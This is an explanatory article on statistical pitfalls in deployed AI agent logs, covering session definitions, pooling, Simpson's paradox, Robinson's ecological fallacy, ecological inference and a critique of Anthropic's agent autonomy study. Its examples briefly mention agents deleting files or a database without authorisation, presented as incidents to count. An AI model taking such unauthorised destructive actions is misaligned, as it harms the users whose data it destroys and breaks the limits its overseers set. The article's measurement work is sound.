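# Measurement errors in the logs of deployed AI agents

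## What agent logs record and how they become a number

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until it judges the task finished or a person steps in. Agents write code, handle customer requests and do office work, sometimes for hours at a time. The software keeps a log, a time-stamped record of what people asked for, what the agent did and what results came back. Companies and safety teams use these logs to work out how often agents misbehave, how much freedom people give them and whether a new model is better than the previous one.

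Findings from agent logs are usually reported as a single figure, such as "2% of sessions". To produce that figure, someone has to decide what a session is, whether a customer with a thousand sessions should count for more than a customer with ten, and which records to look at. More data narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct a bad decision, so the figure may still measure something other than what the headline describes.

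### What a record holds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a field-by-field description of what its coding agent, Claude Code, can export to a customer's own monitoring system. When someone submits a prompt, the software logs an event with the prompt's length. Each request to the model adds an event with the model's name, the duration, the estimated cost and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tool call, which is one action an agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending an email, can add two events. One records the decision to allow or refuse the call, and the other records the result, with the tool's name, the running time and any error. Identifiers tie each event to a session and an organisation. Anthropic's *Monitoring* has a similar list for Cowork, a desktop agent, and that list also includes the application's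 version.

By default, both products' logs leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. These logs can be used to count and time an agent's commands, but they don't help in judging whether a command did harm.

Claude Code logs a decision event but no result event for a refused tool call, so anyone who counts result events to measure how often an agent tried something dangerous will miss every attempt that a person stopped. It also logs a prompt event when it starts a turn on its own, so a count of prompt events can exceed the number of prompts that people typed.

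Agent logs group tool calls into turns. A turn is the agent's work from one human input until the agent stops. Turns make up a session, sessions belong to a user, and users usually belong to an organisation. An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. Claude Code's traces record everything the subagent does under the single tool call that started it. If the subagent makes 200 calls of its own, the turn contains either 1 call or 201, depending on whether the subagent's calls are included.

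User-level data is also unreliable. One identifier in these logs marks a device or an installation, which two people can share. When Claude Code works in a company's Slack channels, it acts under an identity shared by the whole organisation, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who requested the work.

### Where a session begins and ends

A session is a linked series of turns that someone has decided to treat as one piece of work. The raw events contain no marker for where a session begins or ends, and products set these boundaries differently.

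In Claude Code, the command that clears the conversation starts a new session identifier, while resuming an old conversation normally keeps the old one. The product's session counter goes up on every resume, and also when a user opens a dashboard that involves no conversation, so it will not match a count of distinct identifiers. The evaluation service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, treats a session as complete after 15 minutes without activity by default, and customers can set this limit anywhere from one minute to one day. AWS's service for running agents also has a "session", with its own idle limit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared logging standard still in development, defines a field for the identifier of a conversation and lists "session, thread" as synonyms. The field is to be filled in only when an identifier is available.

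The *Unified Conversation Model* from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, is a much stricter scheme for assembling conversations from scattered fragments. The conversation is the top-level unit, and either the application or the adapter that reads the agent's records must supply its identity. Software may not infer that identity from the person, the account, the session identifier or how close together two events occurred. A conversation can contain several sessions, and each agent in a session has its own stream of records. A subagent's output stays in its own stream, and the parent's stream contains only a pointer to it, which prevents double counting. Each stream consists of "Talks", which start with input from outside. A Talk consists of runs of the agent's loop, and each run consists of single steps.

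If someone gives an agent a task, goes to lunch for an hour and comes back to finish it, that counts as two sessions under AWS's default rule but one conversation under SkyWalking's scheme.

A Talk is close to a turn, but if a person types a message while the agent is still working, the scheme records it under the Talk already in progress. In 361 Talks from 43 real conversations, Apache SkyWalking found one input in 75.3%, two in 15.8%, three in 5.3% and four or more in 2.5%. Those shares imply at least 1.3 inputs per Talk, so for the same events, a rate per human input would be roughly a quarter lower than a rate per Talk. A rate per model call would be far lower still, since a single run averages thirteen model calls, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Glossary*.

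The scheme also distinguishes messages that the client program generates and shows in place of the agent's, for instance when the connection drops. An analyst who overlooks this distinction attributes to the agent text that no model wrote.

### Unit, aggregation and sampling

Measurement validity is how well a number fits the claim people base on it. Checking the fit requires specifying the target quantity (statisticians call it the estimand), which is the exact quantity the claim is about, including its unit, population and period. For example, "Our agent rarely deletes files without permission" doesn't specify a target quantity, but it could be made exact by using the share of sessions in October, among customers who let the agent run commands, with at least one unauthorised deletion.

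Calculating a rate from a log involves three choices. The first is the unit of analysis, which can be the tool call, turn, session, user or organisation. The second is aggregation, which can mean pooling all records, averaging the rates of separate customers, or checking only whether the event ever happened. The third is sampling, or which records to examine.

The unit determines the denominator, the total one divides by. Exposure is stricter, since it includes only activity in which the event could have happened, measured for example in minutes of agent work or number of tool calls. A session in which the agent had no permission to delete files adds one to a denominator of sessions but nothing to the exposure for deletions. Sessions that look alike in a table can also differ in exposure. If every call carries the same independent risk p, the probability that a session of n calls contains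 at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.01%, this is about 1% for a session of 100 calls and 0.1% for a session of 10. If a team's sessions grow longer, the share of sessions with at least one event will therefore rise even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

### One log with three customers

Here is an invented log in which each flagged session contains exactly one flagged call. The flags were set by a scanner, a program or language model that labels log records by whether they show a given behaviour. We assume for now that every flag is correct, though real scanners make mistakes.

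| Customer | Sessions | Calls per session | Total calls | Flagged sessions | Rate per session | Rate per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 9 | 1% | 0.01% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 10% | 1% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | | 91,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.025% |

A single action goes wrong in 0.025% of calls. This is the rate to use for planning a review team's workload, because a million calls with the same mix of customers would produce about 250 flags.

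The pooled session rate is 2.3%, which is the probability that a session picked at random from all the agent's work contains a flagged action. Nine in ten sessions come from A, so this rate mostly reflects A.

If each customer counts equally, the mean of their rates (1%, 10% and 50%) is 20.3%. A company that cares about its clients equally might well want this figure, but it depends heavily on C's ten sessions. If one fewer of those sessions were flagged, the mean would fall to 17%, while the pooled rate would fall only to 2.2%.

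All three customers, or 100%, have met the problem at least once. This share matters for deciding whom to notify. It can only rise as the log gets longer, and with enough use almost any agent will reach 100%.

The largest of these figures is nearly four thousand times the smallest, and the arithmetic is correct in all of them. Averaging the customers' *call* rates gives another figure, 2.0%, which is similar to the pooled session rate only by coincidence.

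The pooled rate and the mean of the customers' rates differ only in their weights. Write rᵢ for customer i's session rate, nᵢ for its number of sessions, N for all sessions and K for the number of customers:

pooled rate = Σ (nᵢ / N) × rᵢ = 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.3%

mean of customers' rates = (1 / K) × Σ rᵢ = (1% + 10% + 50%) / 3 = 20.3%

Sampling can shift the weights unintentionally. If reviewers draw 100 sessions at random, they should expect about 90 from A, 9 from B and 1 from C, with a 35% chance of getting none from C. If they instead draw ten from each customer and pool the thirty, the expected share of flagged sessions is 20.3%, the average of the customers' rates, because each customer counts equally. To recover the 2.3% share across all sessions, they have to weight each customer's result by its share of sessions. Sampling individual calls works even worse, because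 a random 1,000 of the 91,000 will contain no flagged call about 78% of the time.

The definition of a session also affects the pooled rate. Suppose every session at A includes one 20-minute break. If a new session starts after 15 minutes of inactivity, each of these sessions is split in two. A then has 1,800 sessions, still with 9 flags, and the pooled rate falls from 2.3% to 1.2% even though the agent took the same actions.

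The margin of error is a separate problem. Sessions from the same customer tend to resemble each other, so a thousand sessions from three customers carry less information than a thousand from unrelated customers.

### Guides to log analysis

Researchers met most of these problems on the web long before agents existed. In *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2014) drew mainly on years of search-engine logs at Microsoft and Google. They valued logs for recording what people do rather than what they remember doing, but were open about the limits. Someone who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have given up or may have read the answer on the page. A log is ambiguous in the same way when a user stops replying to an agent.

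Many of the faults they catalogue also occur in agent logs. A cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a browser, identifies the browser rather than the person using it. When a browser reloads a saved page, the log can miss that view and record two events for three page views. A small change in the logging code can also alter what an event means. For example, before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged certain failed permission requests as rejections by the user, and since then it has logged them as automatic decisions. A chart of user rejections could therefore dip on the day of the upgrade even if nobody's behaviour changed.

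Dumais and colleagues also described a version of exposure, which they called triggering. A feature that shows the weather can only affect searches about the weather, so comparing all searches dilutes the effect with searches the feature could not have changed. They advised marking the relevant searches in both groups and comparing those. A team that studies unauthorised deletions could likewise mark the sessions in which the agent was able to delete something.

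*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, is the closest thing to a manual for analysing AI systems' logs. It sets out seven steps: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore them by hand and by machine, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it against human labels, and use the results. Its running example is a search for refusals in a cybersecurity test on which a model had scored unexpectedly low. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. Dubois and colleagues then built a scanner from a language model and gave it whole transcripts rather than single messages, since a model may refuse at first and comply later. Such a run counts as an attempt at the task when scored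 as a whole, although scoring each message separately would find a refusal in it.

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading records from rare but important categories at a higher rate than they occur. This is sensible for exploration, but it distorts a percentage unless the analyst reweights the records. In their example, they also removed incomplete runs before starting. That is routine cleanup in a test, but it can bias a rate measured in a deployed product, because the sessions that break off halfway may be the ones in which something went wrong.

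In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer four principles rather than a procedure: decide what the analysis is meant to validate, confirm that the log contains the information this requires, have humans check the labels, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes. They tried these on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and a second model plays the customer. Its usual score, pass∧5, is the estimated share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores only about 33%.

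The team searched the logs for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Language models examined these tasks first, and then people did. The team judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's written policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the 25 tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

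If the 25 sound tasks average 40.0% and all 50 average 20.8%, the faulty ones must average about 1.6%, so removing them halved the denominator and barely changed the numerator. The corrected score therefore depends almost entirely on which tasks are judged faulty. It is a little uncomfortable that the search started from tasks agents failed, because dropping failures always raises a score, but the manual check protects the finding. A separate review by a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among these 25. The two language models that Kirgis and colleagues used as judges flagged 35 and 33, so an evaluator who trusted either one without checking would have used a different denominator.

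Their first principle includes the point that different goals require different standards of proof, which applies well beyond benchmarks. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that a coding agent has deleted a database. People can check each candidate by hand, so false alarms do little harm and the scanner should flag even doubtful cases. To estimate a percentage, or how strongly a behaviour is associated with success or failure, the analyst has to know the rates of both false alarms and misses, because either can bias the result. In the three-customer log, one verified call is enough to show that the agent has done the thing at least once, but the 2.3% depends on how many of the 23 flags are correct and how many of the 977 unflagged sessions contain a missed case.

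Both 2026 guides focus mainly on evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as something done during a benchmark evaluation. Dubois and colleagues also discuss chatbots and scanners in live products, but their worked example is a set of 40 security challenges with ten attempts at each. In such an evaluation, the evaluator picks the tasks, fixes the number of attempts and has an answer key. In a deployed product, users choose the tasks, so one task may appear 900 times and another ten. The vendor's software determines where each session ends, and there is no fixed list of tasks to check the denominator against.

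## Robinson's census study and inference from groups to individuals

Dashboards for deployed agents often show totals and percentages for each customer or team. If the customers who let the agent act without asking permission also have fewer incidents, that doesn't show that sessions without permission checks are safer, because the dashboard compares customers, not sessions. Social scientists have warned for decades that using group data to draw conclusions about individuals can give the wrong answer, even the wrong sign. The standard demonstration uses census data from 1930.

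### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson calculated how strongly two pairs of characteristics in the 1930 US census were correlated, first among people and then among places. The census covered 97.3 million people aged ten and over, 3.9 million of them illiterate.

Illiteracy was 9.9% among the foreign-born and 3.1% among people born in the United States, a weak positive correlation of 0.118 between being foreign-born and being illiterate. Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born residents in each place with the percentage of illiterate residents there. This correlation was negative, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate.

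| Correlation with illiteracy | People | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

The correlation between race and illiteracy has the same sign among individuals as across the nine divisions, but it is much weaker among individuals. About 16.3% of Black people were illiterate, against 2.7% of white people. That gap is large, but the individual correlation is modest because most people in both groups could read. Across the divisions, the correlation is close to perfect.

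Robinson called a correlation computed across areas "ecological". He listed well-known studies of voting, crime and school attendance that used such correlations to learn about individuals, and concluded that ecological correlations can't validly replace correlations among individuals.

In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used incorrect state-level data, and that the state correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy should be −0.46 rather than −0.53. The correlation still changes sign between states and individuals. In *Expeditie Robinson* (2018), a Dutch essay on the history of Robinson's paper, Starmans calls the errors small and doesn't think they weaken its warning.

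In 1958 the sociologist Hanan Selvin coined the name "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. The idea is older than Robinson's paper. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes an article that traces it to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who wrote about the mistake in 1939.

### What group averages leave out

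Robinson's explanation starts from a two-by-two table of race and illiteracy. The census counted 6,702,000 people in New England, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. A correlation between areas uses only the two percentages, 1.1% and 3.6%, and not the number of people who were both Black and illiterate, which was 4,000. Any number from zero to 76,000 would have produced the same two percentages, so the same area figures can result from very different relations between race and illiteracy among individuals.

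The same point can be put in terms of covariance, the average product of two measurements' deviations from their means. Let x and y be the measurements for one person, x̄ and ȳ the averages for everyone, x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ the averages in group i, and wᵢ that group's share of all people. Each person's deviation splits into two steps, from the person to the group average and from the group average to the overall one:

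x − x̄ = (x − x̄ᵢ) + (x̄ᵢ − x̄)

After splitting y in the same way, multiply the two and average over everyone. The mixed terms disappear, because deviations from a group's own average add up to zero within that group. This leaves

total covariance = Σ wᵢ × covᵢ(x, y) + Σ wᵢ × (x̄ᵢ − x̄)(ȳᵢ − ȳ)

where covᵢ is the covariance among the members of group i. The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. Someone who has only group averages can calculate the between-group part and learns nothing about the rest. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the total was positive and the part between states was negative, so the part within states must have been positive and larger.

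This also explains why correlations between areas tend to be so high. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and averaging removes the variation among people in the same area from those standard deviations. Robinson's version of the formula can be rearranged as

r(people) = ηx × ηy × r(areas) + √(1 − ηx²) × √(1 − ηy²) × r(within areas)

where η² is the share of a measurement's variation that lies between areas. When analysts merge small areas into larger ones, both η's fall, and the correlation between areas usually has to rise to make up for it. Robinson's figures for race show this, going from 0.773 for states to 0.946 for divisions. An analyst who regroups an agent's customers by industry should expect the correlations to move as well, even with the same sessions underneath.

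Agent logs have more levels than the census. Starmans points out that an "individual" at one level can be a group at another, as when researchers measure one person repeatedly. A session is a single record in a comparison of sessions, but it is also a group of tool calls, so a relation across sessions may not hold among the calls within them.

### Two organisations and an approval setting

Suppose two organisations use the same agent. In auto-approved sessions, the agent carries out its tool calls without asking anyone, while in manual sessions a person approves them. Organisation A auto-approves 80% of its sessions and Organisation B auto-approves 20%. The figures below are invented.

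| Organisation | Approval | Sessions | Sessions with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Auto | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| A | Manual | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| A | All | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| B | Auto | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| B | Manual | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| B | All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Both | Auto | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Both | Manual | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |

A dashboard with one row per organisation would show that A uses far more auto-approval and has less than a third of B's incident rate. In the pooled session records, auto-approved sessions also have a lower incident rate than manual ones, at 3.6% against 4.2%. Yet within each organisation, auto-approved sessions have twice the incident rate of manual ones. B uses more manual approval, and it might also do riskier work, which would raise its incident rates for both kinds of session.

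With x = 1 for an auto-approved session and y = 1 for a session with an incident, the covariance is 0.0048 within organisations and −0.0063 between them, for a total of −0.0015. The pooled comparison would therefore mislead someone choosing a setting, because it associates auto-approval with fewer incidents when the association within organisations is with more.

The reversal in the pooled records is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper.

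Simpson's paradox is easy to confuse with the ecological fallacy, but it can arise even when the analyst has every session record and pools them. The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individual-level variables from group averages that don't establish it. Either can occur alone. Suppose A had 19,000 sessions and B still had 1,000, with all the percentages inside each organisation unchanged. The pooled rates would then be 2.1% for auto-approved sessions and 1.7% for manual ones, so there would be no Simpson's paradox. The dashboard would still show 1.8% for A and 6% for B, and a reader who treated those averages as evidence about individual sessions would still be wrong.

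The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. If a reviewer picks an auto-approved session at random from the log in the table, the chance that it contains an incident is 3.6%. The comparison within organisations is much more relevant to an organisation deciding whether to turn on auto-approval, but it is still only an association. People may reserve auto-approval for particular kinds of task, and those tasks may differ in risk.

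Splitting the data further does not always help. If auto-approval makes sessions longer, and longer sessions give more opportunity for an incident, comparing only sessions of equal length would leave out part of the harm that auto-approval causes. The analyst has to know something about how the groups arose. If the mix of users changes over time, the groups can be months as well as organisations.

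### Estimating session rates from totals

The safest remedy is to get the session records. Political scientists often can't get individual voting records, because ballots are secret, so they have developed methods, called ecological inference, to estimate individual behaviour from group figures such as precinct totals. A customer, auditor or outside researcher who sees only an agent's dashboard is in a similar position.

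Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published the most cautious method in 1953. Let X be the share of an organisation's sessions that are auto-approved and T its overall incident rate. The unknowns are a, the incident rate in auto-approved sessions, and m, the rate in manual ones. They must satisfy

T = X × a + (1 − X) × m

Since a and m must both lie between 0 and 1, a can't be higher than T / X or lower than (T − (1 − X)) / X. If the upper limit is above 1, it becomes 1, and if the lower limit is below 0, it becomes 0. Swapping X and 1 − X gives the limits for m.

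| Organisation | Possible auto rate | True auto rate | Possible manual rate | True manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% to 2.25% | 2% | 0% to 9% | 1% |
| B | 0% to 30% | 10% | 0% to 7.5% | 5% |

These ranges assume only that the totals are correct. If they are, the ranges contain the true rates, but they don't show whether auto-approval goes with more incidents or fewer. With the two organisations pooled, either rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7.8%.

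Bounds are narrowest for a kind of record that makes up almost the whole group. In the New England census figures, the illiteracy rate among white people had to lie between 2.5% and 3.7%, while the rate among Black people could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The lower bound is especially weak for rare events, because it rises above zero for auto-approved sessions only when the incident rate is higher than the share of manual sessions. An organisation with a 1.8% incident rate would need to auto-approve more than 98.2% of its sessions before it could prove from its totals that any auto-approved session had an incident.

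Leo Goodman's regression, also from 1953, gives a single answer by assuming that a and m are the same in every group, apart from random variation. It fits a straight line through the group totals. In the example, the line through A and B gives an incident rate of 0.4% for auto-approved sessions and 7.4% for manual ones. Auto-approval would appear to cut incidents by about 95%, even though auto-approved sessions have twice the incident rate of manual ones within each organisation. The estimates reproduce both organisations' totals exactly and fall inside all four ranges in the table, so a reader could not detect the mistake from the dashboard.

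As the political scientist Gary King explains in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, the method he proposed in 1997 combines the bounds with Goodman's regression. The equation for T confines each organisation's possible pairs of a and m to a line. King's basic model treats the true pairs as draws from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. It estimates this distribution from all the lines together, then estimates each organisation's likely position on its line. Organisations can therefore have different rates, and every estimate stays within the bounds.

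The basic model still assumes that the rates are unrelated to X. This assumption is false in the example, where both rates are five times as high in the organisation that uses less auto-approval. In a 1998 review of King's book, David Freedman and colleagues presented data sets on which the procedure failed, and the two sides continued the dispute in a statistics journal the following year.

The assumption also fails in Robinson's data. *Ecological fallacy and covariates in the estimation of voters transitions* (2014) checked it directly, using the census counts of illiterate people by race within each state. In states with a larger share of Black residents, illiteracy was higher among both Black people and US-born white people. The paper cites an earlier reanalysis by Glenn Firebaugh, who argued that the real determinant was whether a state was in the South.

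That suggests adjusting for whatever makes the groups different. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) compares the condition this adjustment relies on to "selection on observables" in causal inference, where researchers assume they have measured every factor that would otherwise distort a comparison. For the two organisations, a good measure of how risky their work is might be enough, but researchers can't tell from totals alone whether they have included every factor they need. The paper notes that ecological inference is regularly used in US voting-rights cases to show that voting divides along racial lines, sometimes without anyone asking whether the ecological fallacy could apply.

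### Multilevel models

When individual records are available, a multilevel model can estimate both relations within groups and differences between them. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) applied one to the 1930 data. The model predicted the odds of illiteracy from each person's race and nativity and from whether their state had Jim Crow laws that segregated education, while allowing the states to differ.

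States still differed substantially after the model accounted for who lived in them. The individual-level associations with race and nativity became considerably weaker, and the segregation laws had strong effects, which were largest for Black people. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) discusses the same reanalysis and notes that models with variation between states fit much better than simple national percentages.

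Robinson's tables suggest this. In the four divisions the paper printed in full (New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific), 4.1% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate. Subtracting these divisions from the national totals gives rates of 19.2% and 2.9% for the other five, which include the whole South. The national correlation of 0.203 is calculated correctly, but it averages over places where the gap was small and others where it was much larger.

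A simple form of the model, presented in *A simple method for distinguishing within- versus between-subject effects using mixed models* (van de Pol and Wright, 2009), separates within-group from between-group effects by centring each measurement within its group. For the approval example, the analyst would enter each organisation's share of auto-approved sessions as one predictor and each session's deviation from that share as another. On a plain percentage scale, this gives a difference of +3 percentage points within organisations and −7 points between them. Pooling the sessions without the split gives −0.6 points, which mixes the two effects and describes neither organisation.

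The +3 is an average of 1 point in A and 5 points in B, so a fuller model would let the effect of auto-approval vary by organisation. Two organisations are far too few to estimate that variation reliably. A multilevel model also doesn't solve the causal problem, because analysts can't tell whether people choose auto-approval for safer or riskier tasks unless the log describes the tasks.

### From individuals to groups

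The opposite mistake, which Starmans calls the atomistic fallacy, is to assume that a relation among individuals also holds among groups. Someone who knew only that auto-approved sessions have twice the incident rate would wrongly predict more incidents at A than at B.

In the 2004 US presidential election, about 62% of voters with incomes over $200,000 chose the Republican, George W. Bush, against 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. Yet Bush won the fifteen poorest states and lost most of the richest. Gelman, Shor and colleagues (2007), in *Rich state, poor state, red state, blue state*, reconciled the two patterns with a multilevel model and found that income made more difference to voting in Republican states than in Democratic ones.

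Subramanian and colleagues use a similar name, "individualistic fallacy", for the broader fault of studying individuals as if their surroundings didn't matter, which they blame partly on Robinson's influence. According to Harvard Medical School, they did not dispute the original calculations. They objected to the lesson that later researchers drew, that only individual data deserve trust. *Revisiting Robinson* shows that such researchers would miss the effect of a state's segregation law, which applies to everyone in the state and so has to be studied by comparing states.

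*Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* observes that a group's characteristics can affect the outcomes of its members. Robinson therefore went too far in taking it as obvious that every study using area data was really about individuals. For example, if a company makes auto-approval the default, its staff may get out of practice at reviewing commands, and their manual sessions could get worse too. Comparing auto-approved and manual sessions inside that company would miss this effect, since it harms both, but comparing companies before and after the change could find it. When the decision is about a company-wide policy, the company is a reasonable unit of analysis, although differences between companies can still distort the result.

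*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes using usage logs to infer how far a workforce has progressed from first noticing an AI tool to building its work around it. The scheme has five stages (Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed), each with a published threshold. It deliberately classifies cohorts, such as teams, departments or rollout waves, and never individuals. Young argues that organisational change is a property of a population, and that scoring each employee would turn the system into surveillance and make the usage data less honest.

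This is a legitimate target quantity, and it avoids the ecological fallacy as long as the conclusions are only about the cohort. So far Young has tested the software only on synthetic populations, where it could distinguish a healthy cohort from five kinds of failing cohort. Young acknowledges that nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds against real outcomes.

A safety team would commit the same fallacy if it found fewer incidents in cohorts at the Embed stage and concluded that heavy users are safer. The early cohorts might be engineering teams with good test environments, for example, while the heaviest users within each team cause most of the incidents. Cohort averages can't rule this out, but the safety team can check without publishing anything about named employees. For each cohort, it could count the sessions with each combination of heavy or light use and incident or no incident,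 withholding counts small enough to identify someone. Those four counts show how usage relates to incidents within the cohort, which separate totals for usage and incidents can't show.

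## Turns, sessions and tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses the company's own logs to study how much freedom people give their agents and how risky the agents' actions are. The logs come from two sources. One is Claude Code, where Anthropic can link requests into turns and sessions. The other is the public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls at random and had Claude classify each one separately, using the instructions and conversation history that came with it.

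The Claude Code data contains whole histories, but from a single product that people use mostly for programming. The API sample covers thousands of customers but shows only individual actions. The main results use three different units: turns, sessions and tool calls.

| Measure | Source | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns | Claude Code | Turn | 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
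| Full auto-approval | Claude Code | Session | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Interruptions by the user | Claude Code | Turn | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Human involvement | Public API | Tool call | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Irreversible actions | Public API | Tool call | 0.8% |

### The longest turns

Half of all Claude Code turns end within about 45 seconds. Over the months before the study, this median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

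The 99.9th percentile is the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. To find it, an analyst sorts all the turns by length and counts each one once, regardless of who made it, so a very small number of people can change the result. SyFI Trace Atlas, a University of Washington project on the logs of coding agents, computes percentiles of response time in the same way.

Suppose 10,000 people make 100 turns each in a week, for a total of a million turns. The 99.9th percentile is the duration that the longest 1,000 turns exceed. At first it is 25 minutes, and 25 heavy users make half of those 1,000 turns, with each user making 20 that last more than 45 minutes. Then another 25 people start making 20 turns of that length each. Now 1,000 turns last more than 45 minutes, so the percentile rises from 25 minutes to 45, although the other 9,975 people work as before.

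Anthropic deliberately focused on the longest turns because they are the most informative about the most ambitious uses. In a thread jbredeche started on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one reader objected that the extreme tail might only show how extreme users behave, and found the lack of a clear trend in the lower percentiles suspicious. Another replied that most requests are quick questions or small fixes, whose length depends on the task and not on what the model can do. I think both have a point. The longest turns are a reasonable place to look for ambitious work, but they can't show how widespread it is.

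It is also easy to omit the percentile when reporting the figure. TechRadar reported that Claude Code was working autonomously for over 45 minutes, compared with under 25 three months earlier. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

The 99.9th percentile of turn duration fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied population may have changed the distribution. It also suggests that people had moved from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

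New users can lower an extreme percentile even if existing users don't change their behavior. If new users supply half of all turns and none of the long ones, the new 99.9th percentile is the old users' 99.8th. The size of the drop depends on the shape of the tail. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics on software teams, reports 27 minutes at the 99th percentile and 94 at the 99.9th for a separate set of Claude Code logs. If the tail follows a power law between those points, the 99.8th percentile is about 65 minutes, so the new users would cut the 99.9th percentile by almost a third.

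The stable median is just as ambiguous. Anthropic says a fast-growing product would be expected to have one, since inexperienced newcomers give the agent less latitude. Turns could be getting longer for every group of users while the newcomers hold the median down. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in Reddit data from 2007 to 2014. The average comment got shorter over any fixed period, but within each yearly cohort of users, comments grew steadily longer after an abrupt initial drop. The Hacker News reader who disliked the tail asked for percentiles by cohort, which would be a way to check for this pattern in Anthropic's data.

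### What elapsed time measures

Anthropic measures the length of a turn, from when Claude starts work to when it stops, and calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models and subagents working in parallel both shorten turns. One setting makes Claude Opus 4.6 generate output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generation, this setting would cut it to 18 minutes, though Claude would do the same work with no more supervision.

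Some of the time is also spent waiting. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had waited over three hours for an automated build and test process to finish, and another that was repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Jellyfish's main measure, like Anthropic's, is elapsed time. Jellyfish also counts active minutes, those with at least one sign of activity from the program. A percentile of active minutes would better indicate how much work the agent did alone.

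Anthropic's main argument about causes is that autonomy would have jumped with each model launch if it depended only on capability, but it rose smoothly. The evidence for this is modest. The chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any jump over a week, and gradual adoption of a new model would spread it further. *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, from the newsletter Latent Space, reports a dip in the same chart and then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90, within the range for Opus 4.6. Early adopters may give a new model unusually long tasks, so even a visible jump might not be due to the model's abilities alone.

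The study also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but its argument gives that warning too little weight. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the turn length is the time the agent took. If an agent finished a five-hour human task in 42 minutes, it would match both figures, and there would be no gap between the autonomy it could handle and the autonomy it was given.

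### Experience and auto-approval

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that users' trust grew steadily, but notes that the product asked for approval by default, so some people may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves.

The users at the curve's later points are only some of those at its earlier points, and most people who reach a tenth session may never reach a 750th. Barbosa and colleagues found that Reddit users who stayed longer had, from the start, been more active and written shorter comments than those who left early.

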